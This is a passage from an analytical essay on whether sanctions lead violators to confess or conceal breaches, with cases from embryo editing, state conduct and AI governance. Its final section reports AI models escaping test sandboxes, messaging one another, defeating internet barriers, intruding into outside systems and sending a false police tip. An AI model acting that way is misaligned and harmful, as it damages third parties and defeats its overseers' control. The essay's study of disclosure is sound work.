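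Rebrikov also had the facilities to attempt an edited pregnancy in secret, since his laboratory was inside a clinic that performed about 10,000 rounds of IVF a year. But he would have needed a willing couple, embryologists and doctors, and his own team was telling conferences that it had neither the couple nor the technique. A secret baby would also have been of little use to him. He said he wanted to prove the method so that clinics would adopt it, and he could not do that with a child he had to hide.

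Rebrikov talked less after the summer of 2019. By October he had stopped replying to most journalists and refused to say when he might apply. Cohen attributes this to weariness with the press, some of which had badly misrepresented Rebrikov's work. Because his interviews dropped off just as the ministry was taking a firmer line, the change could look like concealment, but he had already made his plans public.

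### China's new crime

China is the country where the law clearly became harsher. In 2019 its health commission drafted rules that would have required work like He Jiankui's to get approval from the highest administrative level. Since 2021 implanting an edited embryo in a person has been a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. Editing embryos in a laboratory remains legal.

He Jiankui has adapted his work to the limits on embryo editing but still speaks out publicly. After his release in 2022, he set up a new laboratory and began work on Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. According to the Genetic Literacy Project (2024), he planned to experiment only on mice, monkeys and unviable human embryos. He said that people had offered to pay him to continue his earlier work in obscure countries with lax rules, and that he had turned them down. In 2025 he posted a picture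 of himself online with the message that "ethics is holding back scientific innovation and progress" (Center for Genetics and Society, *Scientist Jailed for Gene Hacking Babies Says Ethics Are Holding Back Progress*, 2025).

This fits the earlier model, in which the fame-seeker gives up the act when boasting about it is punished too heavily. But we can't safely credit the seven-year maximum sentence. He Jiankui has already been to prison once, and the police presumably watch him more closely than any other embryo researcher in China. He also has less to gain, because he has already been first. He is still secretive about some things, and would not name the Chinese and American companies that were donating to his research.

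The criminal law has not stopped other Chinese scientists from publishing experiments on embryos they do not intend to implant, perhaps because it bans implanting edited embryos but not editing them in the laboratory. A ban on all embryo editing would have given these scientists a reason to hide their laboratory work too.

### Companies in search of a country

Scientists were considering moving their work abroad before the Chinese law. In 2018, American researchers were visiting laboratories in China, hoping to do work they could not do at home. In 2019, Rebrikov said that if governments restricted such experiments, scientists could go to islands in the Pacific.

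American law blocks the work indirectly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authority once somebody places an edited embryo in a woman, but Congress forbids it to consider any application to do so. The FDA "can't even let you try it in humans", the Stanford law professor Hank Greely said in KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*. However good its evidence, a company therefore cannot ask permission as Rebrikov did, though it can lobby Congress, wait or go to another country.

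Preventive, a San Francisco company, has looked for places that allow embryo editing. It has raised nearly $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025) describes a "secretive project" to produce a baby free of a hereditary disease. Executives had said privately that they had identified an interested couple. Long told KQED that the United Arab Emirates was a possible location. Preventive says it will establish whether the procedure is safe before selling it.

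Preventive was secretive even though it planned to obey the law wherever it operated. Fear of punishment probably explains little of this, since looking for a country to work in is not an offence. The company may have worried about rivals, public anger, or giving a government time to ban the work. He Jiankui shared the last of these motives. Anyone who expects the authorities to step in has reason to keep quiet beforehand, even if the plan is legal at the time.

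Other companies have spoken more openly about their work. Cathy Tie co-founded Manhattan Genomics, which broke up after she and her co-founder disagreed about where to operate. In March 2026 she started another company, Origin Genomics, and by September she was showing journalists round its New York laboratory. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that she wants to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Nucleus Genomics, which sells embryo screening for $9,999, is paying for research on heritable editing at Columbia University and hopes to offer editing too one day.

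Scientists at Columbia also published an experiment in 2026. They edited embryos that they did not mean to implant, using a gentler method than He Jiankui's, and warned that clinical use was still premature. One outside scientist thought they might have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among American academics to leave embryos alone. If so, they did it openly, by posting the results online. The agreement carried no penalty beyond the disapproval of colleagues, which was fairly mild this time.

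Companies have to be at least partly open because they need money and customers, so they can be deterred without punishment. Bootstrap Bio, another American start-up, closed in late 2025 because it could not raise more funds. Its founder said few venture investors understood the technology or how it would reach a market. He expected the first customers to be couples who travelled to countries with lenient fertility rules. Tie's former co-founder thought legal uncertainty was putting investors off, and one investor said his firm was staying away for ethical reasons. These details come from 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report.

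Congress imposed its restriction in 2015, so none of this was a response to a tougher American law. It shows how companies behave under a ban that offers no way to apply for permission but can be avoided by going abroad. They have mostly sought publicity and looked for friendlier countries, though some have been somewhat discreet.

Moving abroad may also hide more than it seems to, because a clinic there can advertise freely without following up the children or publishing its failures. Three-person IVF, which uses an egg from a third person to prevent some inherited diseases, is a precedent. American clinics are not allowed to offer it. The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group critical of heritable editing, reported in November 2026 that clinics in countries without regulation now routinely sell it to foreigners, and that doctors had promoted it for other purposes without evidence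 that it worked. The home authority may therefore learn from advertisements that its ban is being evaded but not learn what happened to the patients.

### Births that nobody has announced

No scientist has announced another edited baby since He Jiankui. In December 2019 the Canadian bioethicist Françoise Baylis, who sat on the World Health Organization's advisory committee, was already giving much of the credit to China, Russia and the WHO. Her article *A year after the first CRISPR babies* (Baylis, 2019) cites the draft Chinese rules, the Russian ministry's statement and a WHO appeal to regulators everywhere not to approve such work.

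She may be right, but a year without an announcement was weak evidence. CRISPR dates from 2012 and had led to one announcement in six years. If announcements came at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one would be about 85 per cent, and the chance of eight years without one about 26 per cent, even if no government had done anything. A rate based on a single case is only rough, and the technique has become better and more widely available since 2018, which makes the long gap slightly stronger evidence. But wider knowledge of its dangers would also have discouraged people.

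The gap also doesn't show that there have been no births. Rebrikov said in 2019 that he was "fairly certain" that scientists somewhere were already breaking the taboo in secret. He offered no evidence, and he had a motive to believe this because it made his own plan look less extreme. But He Jiankui kept his project from the public for about nine months after the embryo transfer, even though a whole team was working on it.

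A recent case in China shows how long even a child's death can stay hidden. A six-year-old girl died in 2025 after doctors gave her an experimental gene therapy for a condition that did not threaten her life. The treatment altered her own cells and did not involve embryos. In July 2026 the Shanghai medical school whose hospital had run the trial said it was investigating, according to *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026). *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the scientist responsible had been fired by November. A healthy child born from an edited embryo would give outsiders far less reason to investigate, and the parents would probably want to keep the editing private whatever the law said.

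## States that stopped announcing what had become costly

Governments keep records of what they do in secret, and some later open their archives, so historians can learn what a state hid and occasionally why. The best-known studies concern undeclared wars, covert coups, torture and a secret nuclear programme. In each, a scholar argues that governments became less open about an activity when openness began to do them more harm.

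### Wars without declarations

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that governments largely gave up declaring war because a declaration committed them to a growing list of duties under international humanitarian law, such as those on the treatment of prisoners and the protection of civilians. Until the late 1940s, states formally declared half of all wars between them and ended seven in ten with a peace treaty, according to *The Human Condition and the Laws of War* (2018), a Toynbee Prize Foundation interview with Fazal. Declarations have since become very rare, and peace treaties less common. The United States has fought many wars since 1945 but last declared one in 1942.

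Global Observatory's *Where Have All the Peace Treaties Gone?* (2013) describes why states avoid acknowledging wars. A state held accountable for its conduct in a war may owe restitution, and its soldiers and leaders may face war crimes charges. The rules are now so demanding that even the American armed forces, which try hard to comply, cannot fully do so. States are therefore safer acting as if there were no war and talking of "police actions" or counterterrorism.

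States that omit a declaration of war to avoid legal duties gain little, because the Geneva Conventions of 1949 apply to any armed conflict between their members, even if one side denies that it is at war. The omission may still make those duties easier to dispute. Irajpanah and Schultz (2021), in *Off the Menu*, explain the decline in declarations differently. After 1945, states tried to outlaw war itself, and a declaration came to signal extreme aims, so it was useless at best and often harmful to the state that made it. The UN Charter (1945) and the Geneva Conventions (1949) are too close together for the timing to show which mattered more. But conquests and border changes have also become rarer, as O'Mahoney (2024) notes in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*. The ban on war can explain this, whereas new duties towards prisoners give no government a reason to stop annexing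 territory.

On either explanation, states stopped declaring war because doing so had greater drawbacks than before. But they hid little, since an army crossing a border is easy to see. This is redefinition, one of the four possible responses to a sanction. Fazal's later review, *Is War in Decline?*, concludes that international law has done much to change how governments present their wars, although war in general has not necessarily declined.

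### Coups in place of invasions

Michael Poznansky's book *In the Shadow of International Law* covers regime changes that the United States backed during the Cold War. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another's political independence. Poznansky argues in Lawfare that this rule, which many lawyers think has no practical effect, rarely stopped American leaders from intervening but often led them to do so covertly, even when secrecy made the mission more likely to fail. In an interview with the Cato Institute, he discusses what he calls the "hypocrisy costs" a government faces when it openly breaks a rule it expects others to obey. A government that can plausibly deny involvement avoids most of these costs.

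The Bay of Pigs invasion illustrates the trade-off between secrecy and military strength. In April 1961 President Kennedy cancelled air strikes in support of Cuban exiles, largely to hide the American role, and Cuban forces defeated the exiles within three days. Before the UN Charter, American governments had felt less need to hide their interventions. In 1915, for example, the United States openly sent marines to occupy Haiti.

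The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the obvious counterexample to Poznansky's theory. The Bush administration openly overthrew the Iraqi government without authorisation from the UN Security Council. Responsible Statecraft (2021) concludes that some governments are so set on regime change that nothing will discourage them, though it describes American behaviour after Iraq as mostly fitting the theory.

Lindsey O'Rourke explains the covert cases differently. In her account, which ISSF discusses, American leaders weighed the drawbacks, the stakes and the chance of success, and law had little to do with it. A coup takes fewer resources than an invasion and is less likely to start a war with a superpower, so a president might prefer one even if the Charter did not exist. Separating the two explanations would require interventions that were equally difficult but had different legal cover. Grenada does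 little to separate them, because the United States invaded it openly in 1983 after neighbouring islands asked it to, which fits Poznansky's explanation, but Grenada was also tiny and easy to defeat.

American policy has recently become more open. President Trump publicly acknowledged covert action against Venezuela, a case that the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law examines. In 2026 he named regime change as an aim of the war on Iran, according to the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, a highly critical commentary. Poznansky's theory can accommodate this if hypocrisy now has milder consequences, and the argument about boastful violators also predicts more openness when the penalty falls. But if we infer the consequences of hypocrisy from how openly a government behaves, no case could count against the theory,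 so it needs a separate measure of those consequences.

### Torture that leaves no marks

Darius Rejali, a political scientist at Reed College, argues that public scrutiny changed how democracies torture. His *Torture and Democracy* draws on about 2,000 sources in 14 languages and follows individual techniques from the late nineteenth century to American soldiers' abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. According to Reed College, police and soldiers in the United States, Britain and France pioneered methods that leave few traces, including electricity, ice, noise and stress positions. Other countries then copied them.

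Rejali told Harper's in *Six Questions for Darius Rejali, Author of Torture and Democracy* (2008) that torturers have a motive to avoid leaving marks, because people do not believe a prisoner who alleges torture but has none to show. Dictators usually have less reason to be careful, because they may want the public to see the injuries and be afraid, as Rejali (2004) writes in *Civic power and violence*. Democratisation can therefore make torture harder to document without ending it.

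The pressure to hide torture may depend on whether voters or judges are watching. Voters often feel threatened by the people the police torture, so elections may do little to restrain even visible abuse. Judges are supposed to protect unpopular defendants, and a powerful court that can act on evidence such as scars gives interrogators a stronger reason not to leave any.

Rejali can show that interrogators changed their methods, but the main weakness is that nobody can say how many people they tortured without leaving marks. Monitoring may have prevented a great deal of torture and driven the rest into hiding, or it may have prevented very little. Dictatorships also adopted methods that leave no marks. Rejali attributes this to international human-rights groups, which began to monitor dictatorships too, but interrogators may just have learned from one another.

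His explanation also depends more on detection than on the severity of the penalty. Torturers avoided scars because scars made them easier to catch, and they would have had reason to do so even if the penalty had stayed the same. Dopers likewise switched to drugs that laboratories could not yet detect.

### The reactor at Osirak

Iraq's Osirak reactor, which French companies were building near Baghdad, was under international inspection when Israel bombed it in June 1981. Using several new Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a secret nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before. It also forced Iraq to take a slower, more difficult technical route. The secret programme was grossly inefficient, but within a decade Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

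Before Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, political support in Iraq for a nuclear weapon was "inconsistent at best", according to the National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, which summarises Braut-Hegghammer's article. The reactor was badly suited to making bomb material, and inspectors would have made it hard to divert any unnoticed. After the attack, Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money, and by 1987 his scientists had begun work on the weapon itself, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*.

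Defenders of the attack on Osirak can fairly reply that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, when an American-led coalition bombed its nuclear sites. If the reactor had survived, Saddam might have turned to weapons later and started from a better position. He had also been at war with Iran since September 1980, which gave him another reason to want a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer's sources make it likely that the attack affected what he did, but a history of one country cannot show what he would have done without it.

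Osirak is also an awkward fit for the argument about sanctions because Iraq had not been caught breaking a rule. It had declared the reactor, and Israel attacked because it feared what Iraq would do next. If an enforcer bombs declared facilities on suspicion, even a state that has followed the rules has reason to hide its next one.

Attacks on nuclear programmes are uncommon, as Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, so there are few cases to compare. According to the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, precise strikes may halt a programme temporarily, but countries with advanced nuclear capabilities may respond by intensifying their efforts. The paper also warns that an attack can push a programme underground and leave the attacking state feeling safer than it is.

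### What inspectors know about Iran

Iran had far more advanced nuclear technology in 2025 than Iraq had in 1981. As a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran must declare its nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check it. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had broken these obligations by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new uranium-enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined on 22 June.

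At that point Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade, according to the agency's estimate in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026). Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it, but they have not verified any of it since.

Iran still let inspectors into 12 of its 13 undamaged nuclear facilities at least once by late February 2026, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The exception was a power station in the early stages of construction that held no nuclear material. Inspectors had not entered any of the eight facilities damaged in the attacks, or the new plant at Isfahan. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and since then the agency has inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

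The difference between damaged and undamaged sites is suggestive because both are in one country under one government. But the attackers chose the most sensitive sites, which Iran had the most reason to hide anyway. Rubble might also explain a delay. However, Francois Murphy reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) that the Western powers on the board, citing the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, say no technical obstacle now prevents access.

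In February 2026 Iran told the agency that past attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that removing the threats would allow further cooperation. The agency answered that Iran could not attach such a condition to its obligations.

Political pressure also came before some of the withdrawals. In November 2025 the board demanded details of the uranium stock, and Iran immediately cancelled the agreement on resuming inspections that it had reached in Cairo two months earlier. Inspectors began losing access long before the attacks, which made the problem much worse. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying a protocol that gave them wider access, and they have not seen its centrifuge workshops since.

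Much of what is said about Iran's present activity is suspicion. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In March 2026 Grossi said the agency believed much of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance, but no inspector has seen what the vehicles were doing.

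Iran is also building at Pickaxe Mountain, near the old enrichment plant at Natanz. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* suggests that the site could be a workshop for centrifuges, an enrichment plant or a place for weapons research, but says there is not enough public evidence to tell which. Grossi has no "concrete information" either, according to Ynetnews. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons* reports that American intelligence agencies think Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, is more interested in a bomb than his father was. That is a judgement about his intentions, and Grossi said in March that inspectors had found no sign of a systematic programme to build weapons, according to Dawn's *Atomic agency head says no proof of Iran nuclear weapons programme* (2026).

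Iran has openly refused to give inspectors information it owes them, and it may or may not be hiding something worse. The authority can tell from an open refusal that there is a breach, but not how serious it is.

### Why a state is not a large company

No court can punish a powerful state the way it can punish a company that breaks the law, so punishment depends on whether other governments want it. The IAEA's board waited more than a year after finding Iran in breach before it reported the case to the UN Security Council, as the Western powers acknowledged in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). In September 2026, 23 of the board's 35 members voted to report it. Sanctions were still unlikely because Russia and China can veto them, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

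A violator with a powerful ally can keep announcing its breaches under harsher sanctions. In the earlier worked example, the violator stops announcing at a sanction of 8.75. If an ally's veto blocks seven in ten punishments for both open and hidden breaches, the violator keeps announcing until the sanction reaches about 29, then hides its breaches up to a sanction of 50. States with their own vetoes can be even more brazen, which may help explain the open invasion of Iraq.

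Recognition also has a different value for a state, because a weapon deters only those who know about it. Heavy sanctions therefore don't necessarily silence a state that wants to deter its rivals. North Korea announced in October 2006 that it would test a nuclear bomb, and did so six days later, though it must have expected the sanctions that the Security Council then imposed. Like He Jiankui, it had hidden its early work, when others could still have stopped it, and sought attention once it had something to show.

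States also use satellites and spies to look for breaches that nobody has announced. This raises the chance of catching a hidden programme, so it narrows the range of sanctions at which hiding is worthwhile. But intelligence services make mistakes, so silence can be dangerous for a state even when it has nothing left to hide. In 2003 the American government was convinced that Iraq still had secret weapons programmes, which Iraq had abandoned in the 1990s. Saddam had obstructed inspectors for years, and the United States took his evasiveness as evidence of guilt.

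Finally, a state that discovers a breach may prefer to keep it quiet. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor at Deir ez-Zor that Syria had never declared. Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack for more than ten years, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor. Their silence spared the Syrian government a humiliation that might have forced it to retaliate. The attack seems to have worked better than the one on Osirak, since there is no sign that Syria rebuilt the reactor. Irajpanah and Schultz describe a similar restraint in their account of war declarations, where a government that avoids declaring war finds it easier to keep its aims limited. A treaty body may therefore not hear about a breach from either the violator or the rival that found it.

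### Libya comes clean

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it had been trying to build nuclear and chemical weapons and would give them up. It let in American, British and international inspectors, who removed or destroyed the equipment. INSS's *The Begin Doctrine*, an Israeli analysis, mentions Libya as a case where world powers stopped a programme without bombing it.

Libya bought its nuclear equipment in secret while under US sanctions that dated from the 1980s. It confessed while still under those sanctions, soon after the United States invaded Iraq over alleged weapons programmes. A confession under such severe pressure seems to contradict the argument that harsher sanctions lead violators to conceal. The sanctions were mostly for terrorism, so they are poor evidence of how a penalty for a secret bomb affects secrecy, but they clearly did not stop the work.

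In March 2003, Libya began secret talks with Britain and the United States, and could expect relief from sanctions if it gave up its nuclear programme. In October, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which made hiding the programme much less promising. Historians still disagree about whether fear of invasion or the hope of trade mattered more. Likely discovery and a good offer together persuaded Libya to give up the programme, even though it was facing the same powers that had just attacked Iraq. The same combination later persuaded Lance Armstrong's team-mates to testify.

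The offer Libya accepted in 2003, when it agreed to give up its secret weapons programs, is now harder to repeat. In 2011 NATO aircraft bombed Libyan forces during an uprising, and rebels killed the country's leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited this as a reason never to disarm. A prosecutor can put a witness's deal in writing and a court will usually uphold it, but nobody can bind a foreign government that way for eight years, so a state considering confession has to discount its rivals' promises.

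### Treaties on AI

These histories give reason to expect that some governments would hide forbidden AI work under a treaty with serious penalties. They support Scher and Thiergart's forecast that states would spread large training runs over many small sites. But they rarely show that the sanction itself caused the concealment, because other things changed at the same time. The laws of war grew while states were outlawing war, and the CIA was founded two years after the UN Charter. Comparing similar states that faced different penalties for the same conduct would give better evidence, but there have been too few nuclear programmes to do that.

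Osirak and Iran suggest that a treaty requiring governments to list their large data centres would also give rivals a list of targets. A government that thinks a rival may bomb or hack those sites on suspicion has a reason to leave some off the list, even if it means to obey the treaty. Such an attack would penalise the state for disclosing its sites, even if it had broken no rule.

AI systems would also be easier to move than uranium. Inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, although they had verified nearly all of it before the attacks. The trained parameters of a large model fit on a few hard drives, and a government can copy them before an attack and keep the copies anywhere. The chips needed to train and run such a model are bulkier and use a lot of electricity, so intelligence services would be more likely to find them than the model.

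## What AI companies disclosed in 2026 and what it cost them

In 2026 AI companies announced what their models could do, reported on dangers as their own safety policies required, and admitted accidents. Nearly all the best-known disclosures were about accidents, so they are evidence of whether a company will admit an accident, but poor evidence of whether it would boast about deliberately crossing a red line.

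Companies gain most from announcing capabilities. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that the best American models were powerful enough to be dangerous. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) links these warnings to planned stock-market listings and to the companies' wish to influence how governments control AI. Thallam's *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (2026) recounts a rumour in Congress that Anthropic's warnings about the hacking ability of its model Mythos were marketing. Thallam adds that an engineer may sincerely believe a warning that also sells the product.

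In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, and the company switched them off for everybody, as Fortune (2026) reported. If officials were reacting partly to abilities that Anthropic had advertised, the advertising contributed to the shutdown. The company still gave further warnings in September.

Reports under a company's own safety policy are less voluntary than a boast, because the company has promised them in advance. For example, when a model reaches a danger threshold in the policy, the company is supposed to say so and strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic also publishes a general risk report every three to six months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one of these corrected an earlier safety report and revealed that contractors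 at outside firms had exploited a flaw to use models beyond their assigned work. Anthropic had known about the contractors since April, when an outsider tipped it off. A promise to report regularly makes an embarrassing item harder to leave out, although the company can rewrite its policy.

### The accidents and their dates

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its notice of the break-in by OpenAI's models, on 16 July. The company had detected the intrusion earlier that week and reported it to the police.

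OpenAI found five days later that its own AI agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents' activity, and they linked it to Hugging Face the next day. But in late May, one internal team had seen agents leaving messages for each other and getting forbidden internet access. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what those signs meant.

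OpenAI's first statement was brief. Executives at other AI companies demanded more detail, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July, according to Fortune (2026). On 28 July OpenAI added that the models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. It published a full technical report on 26 August.

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, starting in April. Anthropic notified them on 27 July and went public on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

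The review had missed a set of records. In August Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. It published both results on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

The October disclosures concerned ordinary web forms. An Anthropic model submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through the State Department's public website, a department official said in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The department processed none of them. Another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked it as spam, so detectives never saw it (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026).

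| Accident | When it happened | When the company found it | When the affected party knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models in Hugging Face's systems | From 10 July | 19–20 July | That week, by its own detection | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic models in three organisations' systems | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July (two of the three) | 30 July |
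| Anthropic model in a fourth organisation's systems | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Visa applications by an Anthropic model | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
| False police tip by an Anthropic model | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

In the cases with precise dates, the companies disclosed accidents within eleven days of finding them. Finding them took between nine days, for the Hugging Face intrusion, and about seven months, for the one in January. Philadelphia police, who heard about the false tip after 81 days, called the delay "unacceptable", but Anthropic itself did not know about the tip for the first 72 days.

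The table can include only accidents that became public, so the short gap between discovery and publication is less reassuring than it looks. On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of troubling model behaviour, many of them unpublished. Some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most had caused no known harm, but outsiders cannot check whether the companies published the right ones.

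In the earlier worked example, the violator knows about the breach and decides whether to reveal it. The long delays before discovery show that an AI developer often has to search for its breaches first, and a fear of punishment may affect how hard it looks. If Anthropic had stopped after its first 141,006 test runs, it would not have found a fourth intrusion to disclose. Stopping early resembles the avoidance that Nussim and Tabbach considered impossible to punish, in which offenders never create the incriminating evidence, although here the evidence exists and nobody is required to read it.

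### Why the companies confessed

OpenAI could not easily have stayed silent. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, hired forensic specialists and gone to the police. OpenAI could reasonably have expected somebody to trace the attack, and the story would have looked far worse if somebody else had named the culprit.

Anthropic's July report is better evidence of willingness to confess, because the organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic still faced some risk of exposure, because Irregular, the firm that ran the tests, had to know, and Anthropic was arranging for METR, an independent evaluator, to examine the records. OpenAI's admission nine days earlier had also made confession less embarrassing. In its report, Anthropic praises OpenAI for publishing, then lists ways in which its own accidents were less alarming. For example, Anthropic's newest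 model stopped once it identified its target as real.

Neither company seems to have broken any law by waiting, or to have been legally required to disclose anything. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found that American law generally doesn't require companies to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour unless it leads to something another law covers, such as a leak of personal data or a loss that matters to investors. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, does require reports of "critical safety incidents", but the essay *The Courtesy Regime* argues that even the Hugging Face intrusion fell outside the law's definition, since nobody was hurt and the damage was modest.

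The essay is more convincing on injury and damage than on a further category, models that deceive their developers to get round controls. It argues that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the relevant controls for the test, which is true of the filters that normally block hacking. But the barriers meant to keep the models off the internet were supposed to be working, and OpenAI's August report describes models that defeated them. The essay's conclusion may well be right anyway, because a prosecutor would still have to show deception and a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

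*The Courtesy Regime* also takes seriously the suspicion that the July disclosures were advertisements. A company that admits its unreleased model broke into a well-defended business is also telling customers how capable the model is. If even an accident brings some recognition, companies would be more willing to admit impressive accidents than stupid ones. The suspicion fits OpenAI's July statement, which mentioned "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", but not Anthropic's October report that a model had invented evidence in a murder case, which would attract few customers.

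In early August, *The Courtesy Regime* found no comparable admission from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral or the large Chinese companies. It rightly doesn't treat their silence as evidence of either safety or concealment. It adds that the two companies that confessed got bad press while the silent ones got none, and that the industry would learn from this to keep quiet.

The essay's main example of a developer benefiting from silence soon became less convincing. During a British government test that began on 25 July, evaluators identified 19 unauthorised actions by AI models. OpenAI said that two involved its models and the rest involved models from another developer, which it did not name. The essay treats that developer as having escaped any embarrassment. But by 9 September Anthropic had publicly acknowledged an incident that the UK AI Security Institute had reported from its tests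 of Claude Mythos 5. The other developer was therefore apparently Anthropic, and its silence had protected it for a few weeks at most.

### What the companies paid

The first costs were largely self-imposed. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs. In September it paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to Mills. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped some training and some cybersecurity tests. Nobody has published what these pauses cost, but delays are expensive for companies racing each other to release models. Although the pauses are not sanctions, since no one else imposed them, they still give a company something to lose by admitting an accident if the admission makes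 it harder to carry on as before.

Outsiders soon put further pressure on the companies. An AI safety group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. Greg Casar (2026), a member of Congress, sent Anthropic a list of questions on 10 August. After Anthropic replied, he complained in a second letter that the company had withheld its logs and had not fully answered most of the questions. He also used the dates Anthropic had disclosed against it, pointing out that the first intrusion had gone unnoticed for about three months and that the company had started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

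The White House reacted on 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report on the web forms. Its Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, said that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. In the statement that Curi and colleagues published, the task force's leaders called this process "not optional" and warned that they would not tolerate late notification. They did not name a penalty for failing to disclose or a reward for disclosing.

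Formal guidance followed within days, but it was voluntary. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes recommendations from three federal agencies on accidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's safeguards, even if nobody outside the company is affected. They also invite reports of near misses and ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and identify the root cause. Their definition would probably cover the visa applications, which California's definition does not.

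Hoefer notes that a useful report states exactly what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew, and that a plaintiff or prosecutor needs the same facts to prove negligence.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, made that risk concrete. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer, according to the CBS News report *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents on incidents and safeguards, and later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Merken and Scarcella explain that the agency can act against a company that conceals known dangers or makes false claims about its safeguards, so a company that admits an accident may be supplying evidence that its earlier assurances were wrong.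 The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the task force that demands immediate disclosure, so if Anthropic or OpenAI reports an accident to the task force, it also informs the head of the agency investigating it.

The process has been slower in Europe. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that the EU's AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covers the incidents, since it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act's drafters probably did not anticipate a sealed test that leaked onto the internet. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that by 6 December the European Commission was assessing the companies' replies to its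 questions, and that formal investigations could begin that month.

No regulator is known to have fined either company over the incidents by early December 2026. The sanction that most visibly hurt Anthropic that year was probably the export-control order in June, which was unrelated to these accidents. So when Anthropic reported the intrusions seven weeks later, it knew how much damage the government could do.

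### Fines for the breach and fines for hiding it

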